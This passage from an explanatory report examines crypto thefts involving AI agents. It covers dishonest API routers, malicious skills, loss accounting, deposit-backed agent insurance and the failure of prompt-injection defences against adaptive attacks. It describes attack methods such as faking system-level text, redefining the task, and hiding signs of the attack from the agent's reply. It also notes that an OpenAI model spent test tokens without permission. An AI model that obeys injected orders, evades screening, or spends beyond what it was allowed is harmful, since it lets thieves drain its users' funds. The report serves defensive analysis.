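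Nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether the tool's model did anything wrong. Binance says outside security firms will review its findings, so a fuller explanation may follow. That would be useful to companies that give internal AI tools access to employees' computers.

### Routers that alter what the model said

An agent's software often reaches the model through a router, a service that passes requests to one of several model providers and returns the answers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists advantages including lower costs, a fallback when one provider fails, and a single connection for many models. But the router can read everything that passes through it, because traffic is encrypted separately on its way to the router and on its way to the provider, and the router itself handles plain text.

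A dishonest router can therefore steal from an agent without deceiving the model. Suppose the model issues a correct tool call to pay a supplier 200 USDC. The router can replace the supplier's address with its operator's before passing the call on, and the agent's software will carry out the altered version. The router can also copy any private key or password that appears in the traffic.

The agent's software can't currently detect the change by checking who wrote the tool call. No major provider signs its models' tool calls, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post about research from the University of California. The researchers tested four agent frameworks, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and none checked whether a response had been changed in transit.

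Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers in April 2026 for *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought 28 from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Their bait included credentials for Amazon's cloud service and the private key to a wallet holding ether.

| What the router did | Number of routers |
|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
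| Used triggers that help an attack escape detection | 2 |
| Touched the bait cloud credentials | 17 |
| Took ether using the bait private key | 1 |

The rows may overlap, so adding them up would not give the number of dishonest routers. About 2% of the sample inserted malicious code. This percentage is weak evidence about the large commercial routers, because Liu and colleagues tested free services and ones sold through online marketplaces. It may also be too low for the routers they tested. A router that attacks only under certain conditions can pass a short test, and one that copies a credential for later use may leave no sign.

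Even a router that looks honest may be unsafe, because its operator may get access to models through someone else's leaked key or badly secured server. To test this, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI access key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million text tokens. They also set up decoy routers with weak security, which handled 2 billion tokens of traffic and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent could already act without asking its user, so a malicious command would probably have run unseen.

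Secondary reports have described the study's results imprecisely. OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026) describes "real cryptocurrency theft". Someone took real ether, but from a key that the researchers owned, so the theft doesn't show that any customer lost money. Crosley first wrote about the study in April, after reading only the abstract. In October, after reading the full paper, he rewrote the post and listed his errors.

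This is not prompt injection, because the router changes the answer after the model gives it. The money can go to the wrong person even when the model behaves perfectly, so training the model to resist manipulation doesn't help. Liu and colleagues instead evaluated defences in the agent's own software, including a gate that blocks any action its rules don't allow, a filter for unusual responses, and a log that nobody can edit later.

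*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes a different remedy, a router called AEGIS that handles unencrypted text only inside a sealed part of the hardware, where users can verify which program is running. In the paper's tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of router attack with little loss of speed. It would protect only people who use such a router, and those looking for the cheapest access to a model may be the least likely to choose one.

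### Malicious add-ons

Users can extend many agents with add-ons, often called skills, which give the agent instructions and code for a new task. An add-on installed on a computer with a crypto wallet may be able to search for the wallet's keys and send them to the add-on's author.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, cites a 2026 report by Yomtov of Koi Research on 341 malicious skills, or add-ons. According to the report's title, a bot of the kind the skills targeted helped find them. The count doesn't measure how many people installed the skills or how much money they lost.

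Add-ons are easy to misclassify because a skill can contain both a tampered component (its code) and an indirect injection (its written instructions). A more resistant model might refuse the instructions, but that doesn't help once the code runs. Someone has to examine the skill to know which part did the damage. Calling every malicious skill a prompt injection hides this difference and would inflate any count of such attacks.

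### When a person follows a chatbot's bad link

One user lost about $2.1 million after following a phishing link that ChatGPT had supplied. A phishing link leads to a site that imitates a real one to get a visitor's password, key or approval. ChatGPT didn't control the user's wallet, so the theft depended on deceiving the user.

An outsider's text could still have influenced the model, as the hidden text promoting the fake DeBank site was meant to do. But a chatbot may also give a bad link because a scam site ranked well in a search, even if the site contained no instructions for the model. Either way, the loss depended on what the user did at the site, so a spending limit on an AI agent would not have prevented it.

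In another case sometimes mentioned with these thefts, an OpenAI model spent test tokens without permission. No attacker was involved, so this was the agent's own error.

### Why the cause matters

Each cause needs a different repair, and the wrong one can leave the weakness in place. After AIXBT lost its ether, training it to better resist manipulation would not have kept an intruder out of the dashboard. Replacing all of Bankr's keys after the Grok theft would not have stopped Bankr from treating a post from Grok's account as an order to pay.

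| Case | Best-supported cause | A repair that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| AIXBT | An intruder in the control dashboard | Stronger login security, and a separate approval for transfers |
| 14 Bankr wallets | Unknown | Depends on what the logs show |
| Step Finance | Attackers in executives' devices | Keys kept offline |
| Binance | Infected computers and stolen credentials, with the AI tool's part unexplained | Narrower permissions for employees and tools, and stricter rules at the signing service |
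| Ether taken by a router | A dishonest intermediary that saw a private key | Private keys kept out of the traffic |
| The ChatGPT link | A person who trusted a false site | An independent check of the site's address |

Some measures would help against more than one cause. A cap on transfers could have reduced AIXBT's loss whether the order came from the dashboard or from a public post, if an intruder in the dashboard couldn't raise it. But a cap in the agent's own software wouldn't stop someone who has the private key.

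The people most likely to know the cause may also have reasons to prefer one explanation. An agent's developer may rather admit that a password was stolen than that strangers can persuade the agent to send them money. A company with poor security might prefer to say that its AI was the target of a sophisticated attack, which sounds harder to prevent than a malicious download. Explanations that embarrass whoever gives them, such as Step Finance's, therefore deserve somewhat more trust.

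The best response for the owners of the 14 Bankr wallets depends on how the thefts happened. If someone stole their keys, they should move any remaining money to new wallets if the thief had the wallet keys, or replace their access keys if the thief had those. If someone manipulated Bankrbot, new keys won't help while the bot still accepts the same kind of order, so they would do better to restrict what it can spend or stop using it. Until the cause is known, it is prudent to take both precautions.

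## How much has been lost, and who paid

The one well-documented prompt injection theft from an AI agent took DRB tokens worth about $174,000 at market prices from Grok's wallet in May 2026. The thief returned most of the money, which reduced the loss to roughly $35,000. Totals in the millions or billions also count a game, an agent's blunder and thefts in which nobody has shown that anyone tricked a model.

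Loss can be measured in three different ways. The face-value loss is the number of tokens taken multiplied by their market price at the time. The realised loss is what the thief got by selling them. The net loss is the face-value loss minus the value of whatever was recovered.

| Date | Case | Category | Face-value loss | Realised loss | Returned | Evidence for the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
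| From Nov 2024 | Freysa, three rounds | Persuasion, in a game | $81,000 | $81,000 | Nothing owed | Strong |
| 7 Mar 2025 | Grok's wallet, first theft | Prompt injection | About $8,000 | Unknown | None reported | Thin |
| 18 Mar 2025 | AIXBT | Stolen access | $106,200 | Unknown | None reported | Fair, mostly the operator's word |
| 2025 | Shop trials | Persuasion, with permission | Over $1,200, plus $49,000 in store credit | Unknown | Agent cancelled most credit orders | Strong |
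| 31 Jan 2026 | Step Finance | Stolen access, probably the case also called memory poisoning | $30 million to $40 million | Unknown | $4.7 million | Good |
| Feb 2026 | Lobstar Wilde | Agent's own error, after a request | $250,000 to $450,000 | About $40,000 | None reported | Good, mostly the operator's word |
| 4 May 2026 | Grok and Bankrbot | Prompt injection | $150,000 to $204,000 | Unknown | About 80% | Strong |
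| 19–20 May 2026 | 14 Bankr wallets | Unknown | $150,000 to $440,000 | Unknown | Bankr promised to repay everything | Weak for any cause |
| 29 Oct 2026 | Binance | Stolen access, AI tool's part unexplained | About $6.3 billion | Unknown | About $3 billion frozen | Strong for the break-in, none for an injection |
| — | Link supplied by ChatGPT | Deceived human | $2.1 million | Unknown | None reported | Fair |

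The value of the first Grok theft is an estimate based on the price of ether eleven days later. The AI Incident Database values AIXBT's 55.5 ether at $106,200 on that date, which would make the 4 ether from Grok's wallet worth nearly $8,000. The table omits the ether that a dishonest router took, because researchers had left it as bait.

### Pricing 3 billion DRB

BeInCrypto values the 3 billion tokens at about $174,000, or $0.000058 each. Bankr's founder said that 80% of the funds had been returned. If so, about $139,000 came back and the net loss was about $35,000.

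The unreturned fifth was worth between $30,000 and $41,000, depending on which published price is used. AMBCrypto puts the share returned at 80% to 88%, and at 88% the net loss would be $21,000.

It is also unclear what the 80% is a share of. The thief sold the DRB and repaid in ether and USDC. If the sale pushed the price down and he returned 80% of the proceeds, he returned less than 80% of $174,000. For example, if he got $120,000 for the tokens, he would have paid back $96,000, leaving a net loss of $78,000. The $35,000 figure is the best available estimate, but it could easily be too low.

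### Why $441,000 of LOBSTAR sold for $40,000

Published values for Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift range from $6,000 to $550,000, although the number of tokens, about 52.4 million, is little disputed. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the agent's operator, Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), values the tokens at roughly $450,000 and later says the agent gave away $400,000. Many press reports used $441,000, while ForkLog put the value at about $250,000.

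SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, and that the same tokens were later worth almost $550,000. The lowest figure, about $6,000, comes from MEXC's *SOL AI bot misfires, sends $250k LOBSTAR, holder nets ~$6k* (2026). It is what he had left after reinvesting the proceeds and losing most of them, so it doesn't measure the agent's loss.

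The difference between $441,000 and $40,000 comes from how small tokens trade. LOBSTAR traded in a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds amounts of the token and another currency and exchanges one for the other. Such pools usually set the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Each sale adds tokens and removes some of the other currency, so the next token sells for less.

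Suppose the pool's other currency is worth D dollars, and someone sells tokens with a market value of S dollars. Ignoring fees, the seller receives:

D × S / (D + S)

CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent ‘Lobstar’ gives away meme tokens after social media request* reports that LOBSTAR had $300,000 in liquidity at the time. Liquidity figures normally count both halves of a pool, so sellers could have taken out at most about $150,000, however many tokens they sold. Selling tokens with a market value of $441,000 would then bring in about $112,000 and lower the price by 94%. The $320 in tokens that the agent intended to give would have sold for $319.

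The recipient got much less than $112,000, so the formula doesn't explain the whole difference. CryptoRank says he sold without caring about slippage, the gap between the quoted price and the price a seller gets. Automated traders can exploit such a seller by selling just ahead of him. The price may also have fallen before he sold, or the pool may have held less than reported.

Pash could not have sold the tokens quickly for $441,000 either. A quick sale that day would have raised perhaps $40,000 to $110,000, though a slower one might have raised more. The later value of $550,000 also overstates what a quick sale would have raised, and it depended on the publicity that the mistake created.

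Pash's own outlay was far smaller, because strangers had given the agent nearly all the tokens and it had bought the rest for about $300. He had put $50,000 into the wallet, and fees from people's trading brought the balance to over $300,000 by the end of the weekend. That balance may have included thinly traded tokens, so it shouldn't be treated as cash.

The same problem affects much larger crypto thefts. In May 2026 an attacker used a stolen administrator key to create 1,000 units of eBTC, a token meant to represent bitcoin, with no bitcoin behind them. BlockSec put the loss to the project, Echo Protocol, at about $76.7 million, the nominal value of the new tokens. That is about 93 times the $821,700 that SlowMist recorded, which was lower because the attacker had turned only some of the tokens into real assets.

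### How an attacker's balance became a loss

The published totals for the 14 Bankr wallets differ for another reason. SlowMist's founder identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). SlowMist's database lists the same $440,000 as the amount lost. But the balance may not match the loss, because the addresses could have held money from elsewhere, or the attacker could already have moved some of the stolen funds out.

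AMBCrypto puts the victims' total losses at $150,000, but Bitcoinist reports that some users said they had lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. If both figures were right, the other 13 wallets would have lost nothing, so AMBCrypto may have mistaken the largest individual loss for the total.

The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) gives a third figure, at least $170,000. The article describes Morse code as part of the attack, but that detail belongs to the Grok theft two weeks earlier. The figure may also come from that theft, since it is close to the value of the DRB stolen then.

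SlowMist's entry combines the thefts in the same way, giving the method of the first and the victims of the second. One of those victims, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, said he had found no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. Bitcoinist takes this as a hint that the attacker had obtained private keys. Bankr advised victims to create new wallets on a clean device and check for malware, which also fits stolen keys better than prompt injection.

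### Three totals

How much prompt injection has cost depends almost entirely on which cases one includes.

| Total | Cases it adds | Face-value loss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed prompt injections | Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | $174,000 |
| With persuasion and unresolved cases | Freysa, the shop trials, the first Grok theft, Lobstar Wilde, the 14 Bankr wallets | $860,000 to $1.15 million |
| Everything given the label | AIXBT, the ChatGPT link, Step Finance, Binance | About $6.38 billion (about $43 million without Binance) |

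The second total leaves out the $49,000 of store credit because the agent cancelled most of those orders. It includes Lobstar Wilde's tokens at $441,000, which is 38% to 52% of the total. Valuing them at the $40,000 they sold for lowers the total to between $450,000 and $740,000. The total also includes the Freysa prizes, although they were not stolen.

Step Finance, which blamed compromised devices, accounts for over nine tenths of the $43 million total that excludes Binance. Adding the Binance theft multiplies that total by almost 150. Published figures for the Binance theft range from $6.3 billion to $6.36 billion, partly because of rounding, and the $60 million difference is larger than the losses in all the other cases combined.

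The confirmed theft is less than one dollar in 36,000 of the largest total. A quoted loss in the billions is therefore the size of the Binance theft, and no published evidence shows that the Binance theft involved prompt injection.

### Compared with all crypto theft

Even total crypto theft is hard to measure. For 2025, the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis counted over $3.41 billion by early December, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). TRM Labs counted over $2.7 billion, as Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft* reports. Another firm, Global Ledger, counted $4.04 billion.

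Part of the difference between Chainalysis's total and TRM's may come from thefts from individuals. Fintool's *Trust Wallet's Christmas Nightmare* (2025) cites Chainalysis's figure of $713 million for these thefts. Without them, Chainalysis's total would be about $2.7 billion, the same as TRM's.

*Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) gives a total of $8.74 billion for the first ten months of 2026, or $2.38 billion without Binance. The confirmed DRB theft is about 0.007% of the smaller figure. Single thefts also account for much of these totals. The Bybit hack made up roughly 40% of the money stolen in 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

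At $174,000, the DRB theft was a little smaller than the median crypto hack in the first half of 2026. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counts 207 hacks in that period, with total losses of $972 million. The median loss was about $219,000, but a few enormous thefts raised the average to $4.7 million.

Agents may have lost little so far mainly because few of them control much money, so the small losses don't show that agents resist prompt injection well. To judge that, we would need to know how much money agents hold and how often people try to steal it, and nobody has good figures for either.

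### What the count misses

Small thefts are the most likely to go unnoticed. Halborn's list of major hacks in May 2026 has twelve cases, all above $1 million, so it includes neither Bankr theft. The $3 software licence described by Zscaler would be too small for any such list.

Some prompt injection thefts could be among the personal wallet cases. Chainalysis counted 158,000 of these in 2025, with an average loss of about $4,500. Most of them probably had familiar causes such as phishing or stolen keys. To find the thefts that involved agents, someone would have to ask the victims or examine their software's logs.

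All the thefts in the table involved cryptocurrency, perhaps partly because card and bank records are private. A bank that refunds a customer may file the case as ordinary card fraud and never learn that an agent was involved. The losses of store credit and free goods in the shop trials are public only because the organisers published them.

Incident databases don't solve this, because many of their entries come from the press. The AI Incident Database's entry for the DRB theft relies on two articles, one with $200,000 in its headline and the other with $150,000, and uses the higher figure. The OECD monitor's entry for Freysa counts a game prize as harm.

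These databases can therefore miss losses that got little attention and include famous cases that were not thefts. Two databases may also describe the same event differently, so anyone adding up their entries first has to check the date, wallet and amount of each case to avoid counting it twice.

### Who bore the losses

It isn't obvious who the victim of the DRB theft was. The money in Grok's wallet came from fees on DRB trades, and xAI had never asked for it. The AI Incident Database lists DRB's holders among those harmed. According to CryptoSlate, Bankr's founder said the missing 20% would be discussed with the DRB community. Yet Bankr itself says that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet, and the community doesn't control that account.

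The return of 80% was exceptional. Global Ledger found that victims got back about 6.5% of the crypto stolen in 2025, according to Finance.ua's *В 2025 году из криптопроектов похитили более $4 млрд*. The DRB community says it found out who robbed it, which most victims can't do.

In another case in SlowMist's database, an attacker took $209,000 from a trading service called Renegade. Renegade offered to let the attacker keep 10%, half the share the DRB thief kept without an agreement, and promised not to take legal action. The attacker returned about $190,000 within 45 minutes.

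Freysa's players paid for most of the prizes through their fees. According to an early Bitcoinist report, the developers kept 30% of the fees, which would be at least $15,000 from the first round. AIXBT's operators bore the loss of its ether, although Digital Money Box's *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* quotes the agent's maintainer as saying it had "no impact on us". Holders of AIXBT's token also lost money when its price fell.

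In the Lobstar Wilde case, the recipient's $40,000 came from the liquidity pool, and so from people who had put money into it or who bought his tokens afterwards. Other holders' tokens lost value until the price recovered. The ChatGPT user bore their own loss, and Step Finance lost its own reserves.

Customers did better when a company had the money to repay them and a reason to do so. Binance said it had covered 95% of the stolen funds, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026). It used its own resources, part of its emergency fund for users, and insurance on its futures business. Qazinform's *New clues emerge in $6.3 billion Binance hack investigation* reports that about $3 billion of the stolen assets were frozen. Freezing stops the thief from spending the money, but Binance doesn't get it back until someone releases it.

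Bankr likewise promised to reimburse the owners of all 14 wallets, and SlowMist says the money would come from Bankr's treasury. After thieves took about $7 million through a tampered version of Trust Wallet's browser extension in December 2025, Binance's co-founder promised refunds to every affected user. These promises were voluntary, and the companies' reputations were at stake. A small developer might not have the money to refund users, and might have less reason to do so without much of a reputation to protect.

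### What a model provider's contract covers

A business that loses money through an agent could try to claim it from the company that supplied the model, but it would probably recover little. Hua and colleagues point out that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 both limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

Under a liability cap of twelve months' fees, a customer paying $200 a month could recover at most $2,400. If that customer's agent sent $174,000 to a thief, that would be only 1.4% of the loss. The customer would also have to show that the provider was liable, perhaps with records that only the provider holds.

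### Insurance paid from a deposit

Hua and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, propose an alternative called verifiable agent insurance. The company that runs an agent promises that the agent will follow certain rules, and deposits money to pay customers if it breaks one. Each rule must be one that software can check, such as "pay only these recipients" or "never pay more than $500 at a time".

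1. The company writes the rule as a small program and sets a fixed payout for breaking it. It deposits at least that amount in a smart contract, which also records hashes of the rule and its settings so that the company can't secretly change them.

2. While the agent works, recording software logs its tool calls and any approvals from the user. After each entry it computes a hash of the log so far, signs it and sends it to the user. It also puts a hash on the blockchain at intervals, by default after ten entries or thirty seconds.

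3. A user who believes the agent broke the rule files a claim and puts up a bond. The contract sets aside the payout from the deposit.

4. The company has three days to send the full log to an independent verifier. The verifier compares it with the earlier hashes, which would reveal any later change, and runs the rule on it.

5. If the agent broke the rule, the contract pays the user and returns the bond. If not, the company receives the bond. If the company sends no log, or one that doesn't match the hashes, the user wins automatically.

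This would suit a case like the DRB theft, because a claim under a rule about recipients or amounts doesn't require proof that anyone manipulated Grok. Recording a session cost less than one cent in network fees in the researchers' tests.

Hua and colleagues applied the system to recorded runs from three sets of agent tests to measure how many violations it would catch. In a second version, they changed two of the test environments so that the agents logged more information, such as the user's explicit approvals.

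| Test set | Runs with a violation | Caught with the original logs | Caught with added logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection attacks) | 427 | 93.4% | Not changed |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The AgentDojo result is the most relevant to theft, since some of its attacks are attempts to make an agent transfer money. But it is probably too optimistic, because the researchers could write rules to fit the attacks in the test, including one that forbade sending a particular phishing link. A company writing its rules in advance wouldn't know which link an attacker would use.

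The system also reported violations in 6.7% of the runs that had none, or 7.4% with added logging. In one example, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The system flagged the email as a violation because the address wasn't on its formal list of recipients. If real use produced the same rate and users filed claims, a company could owe payouts for about one in fourteen sessions in which its agent had done nothing wrong.

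Another limitation is that the payout is fixed in advance, regardless of how much the user lost. The researchers' example is 0.1 ether, a little over $200 at May 2026 prices. To cover the DRB theft in full, Bankr would have had to set a payout of $174,000 and keep at least that much on deposit. When several users claim at once, the contract funds their claims in the order they filed them, and any it can't cover wait until there is more money. Hua and colleagues did not work out how a company should set its payouts or how large a deposit it would need.

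A deposit also gives people a reason to attack the agent, because a user could make it break a rule, by prompt injection if necessary, and collect the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should follow its rules whatever the user types, but this incentive makes the deposit resemble Freysa's prize fund. A dishonest company could do the same in its own sessions and recover its deposit before any real customer made a claim.

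Finally, someone has to notice the violation and file the claim. Nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet, so a payout for the DRB theft might have gone unclaimed.

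## What training and filtering the model can and cannot prevent

Model-level defences depend on a model's judgement, either the agent's own or that of a second model that screens text. Developers were trying to teach models to ignore strangers' orders before the first agents had wallets, and these defences have improved greatly since 2024. A patient attacker can still get past them, and even a model that never mistook a stranger's text for an order would have prevented few of the known thefts.

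### Attacks adapted to the defence

Researchers usually test a defence by running a fixed list of known attacks against it and counting how many work. This can be badly misleading, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. Several of these researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which need such defences for their own models.

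Most of the attacks were automated. A program wrote a text, scored the protected model's response and used the score to write better versions. One method trained a language model to write the attacks, another repeatedly varied the most successful ones, and a third used the target's internal calculations to decide how to change the wording. More than 500 people also took part in an online contest.

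The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original reports gave success rates near zero for the majority. The researchers compared automatic search with human contestants on a subset of cases. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded in every case.

Two of the twelve defences mainly guard against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of a model. The other ten concern prompt injection.

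| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is which | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screening by a second model | Over 90% |
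| PIGuard | Screening by a second model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

The tests differed from one defence to another, so these percentages can't be used to rank them. The tests also assumed a well-equipped attacker, with plenty of computing power and an attack program that received a screening model's rating of how suspicious each attempt was. A thief who posts messages to a bot on X doesn't get those ratings, but anyone can download most of these screening models, so a thief could practise on a copy.

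### Where each kind of defence breaks

In 2024 OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks instructions by their source. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then anything that arrives through a tool, such as a web page. OpenAI trained a model on examples in which lower-ranking text contradicted higher-ranking text, to teach it to ignore the lower-ranking text. If a web page contained an instruction to send money, a model trained this way should read it as part of the page's content and not follow it.

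The model still has to work out where each passage came from, and an attacker can make a passage look as if it came from a higher-ranked source. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on the trained defences mostly imitated system-level text. In a large 2025 contest, attackers also faked the model's reasoning and pretended that its session had restarted, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Ranking gives even less protection when the attacker is the user. Freysa's players and the man who asked Grok to decode a message wrote to the agents as users, so they had a user's rank without any disguise.

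A developer can also train a model on examples that contain injections, so that it learns to carry on with the user's task regardless. MetaSecAlign reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks supplied with AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tests, to 2%, but attacks adapted to the defense succeeded 96% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier research on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of manipulated pictures did not protect a model against new manipulations. Only generating new attacks against the model during training gave meaningful protection. The small Qwen model that Patlan and colleagues trained to resist false memories may also be vulnerable to attacks that were not in its training data.

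Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching require no training. Spotlighting adds markers so that the model can tell the user's request from retrieved material, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after that material in case the model has forgotten it. The success rates of fixed attacks fell as low as 1%. Both methods assume that an injection distracts the model from its task, but a common type of adapted attack presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to take first to complete the task. Reminding the agent of the task therefore made no difference. The fake software licence that Zscaler found works in the same way.

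A second model that screens text is easy to install because the main model stays the same. Many attacks that got through looked like ordinary workplace instructions, and a screen strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Combining several screens did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider screens useful because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

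MELON checks the agent's behaviour instead of the wording. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call anyway, the call probably came from an injection. However, an attacker who knows about the second run can write text that works only in the first. Data Sentinel failed because the successful text redefined the assigned task, so nothing looked like a change of task. Freysa's winner redefined the payment function in much the same way.

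### The public contests

Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, runs large public contests in which people attack AI agents for prizes. The UK's AI Security Institute hosted the spring 2025 contest. According to The Decoder, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. Some of the successful attacks led to illegal financial transactions in the simulated scenarios. Every model failed at least once in every category of test.

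Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time in that contest, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Both rates are higher than the 3.4% for all 1.8 million attempts, so they must be based on a narrower count. The difference still matters for agents that hold money, because an agent that takes orders only from its owner remains exposed to indirect injections, the more effective kind.

A second contest focused on indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed its 41 scenarios with the UK institute and several AI developers, and describe them in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also took part in the research. Each contestant controlled one passage in an email, file or web page that an agent would read. The passage had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, and usually had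 to leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Software checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model judged the reply.

The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose in proportion to attempts throughout, so contestants had not begun to run out of attacks that worked. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models.

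Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. The bound is less reliable for theft, because an attack that moved the money but left a clue in the reply would have counted as a failure in most of these scenarios, even though a thief has little need to hide a crypto transfer that has already settled.

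### Results for current models

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, includes results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 indirect injections in 28 scenarios. An attack had a 0.2% chance of success in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

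In December 2026, Gray Swan published its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's two Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection best, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model anyone can download and run.

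| Model | Source of the figure | Success rate, up to 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | System card, July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | System card, July 2026 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | System card, July 2026 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | System card, July 2026 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | System card, July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tracker, December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Tracker, December 2026 | 2.5% |
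| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tracker, December 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Tracker, December 2026 | 94.3% |

The two sets of tests may have used different attacks, so small differences between them mean little. Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks, since it carries out private evaluations for AI labs, but Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full control of the findings. No plausible bias would explain the gap between 2% and 94%. A developer who builds a payment agent on a freely downloadable model may get very little of the protection that the best closed models offer.

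Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. This suggests that shopping agents that click through a website's checkout are at risk, though the model tested is now several versions old.

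OpenAI found a similar difference in GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), direct injections in the chat rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

System cards from different companies are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests. In VentureBeat's comparison of four developers, Anthropic used Gray Swan's attacks, an automated attacker called Shade and 129 browser environments, while OpenAI used an internal test of the connections between its model and other services. A newer model may also be weaker in some respects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's November 2026 system card by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as having observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both models. OpenAI then adjusted which requests they refuse. Jailbreaks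 differ from prompt injections, but both rely on wording that gets a model to break its rules.

### How much resistance has improved

The GPT-4 model behind Freysa gave away its whole prize fund in November 2024. In spring 2025, attacks chosen from Gray Swan's contest succeeded against the tested models 20% to 60% of the time on the first try, and almost always within ten tries. Later that year, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report's figure of about 50% success within ten attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, then the most resistant model on another Gray Swan benchmark, failed 33.6% of the time within ten attempts.

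The 2% results of 2026 are much better, even allowing for the different tests. Google's progress is especially clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable of the 13 models in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and Gemini 4 Argon came first in the tracker.

Some of the improvement may apply only to known attacks. The benchmark in the Opus 5 card used a fixed collection of attacks, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues showed to be unreliable. Gray Swan also gives developers the contest attacks that worked on their own models, to help them make later models more robust. A new model may therefore have learned to resist those attacks, or similar ones, without becoming equally good at resisting new ones. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, has warned that attackers have begun to use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

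However, tests with adaptive attacks also show progress, so the improvement isn't only a result of testing with fixed attacks. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites Anthropic's system card as reporting that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

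1 − (1 − p)^n

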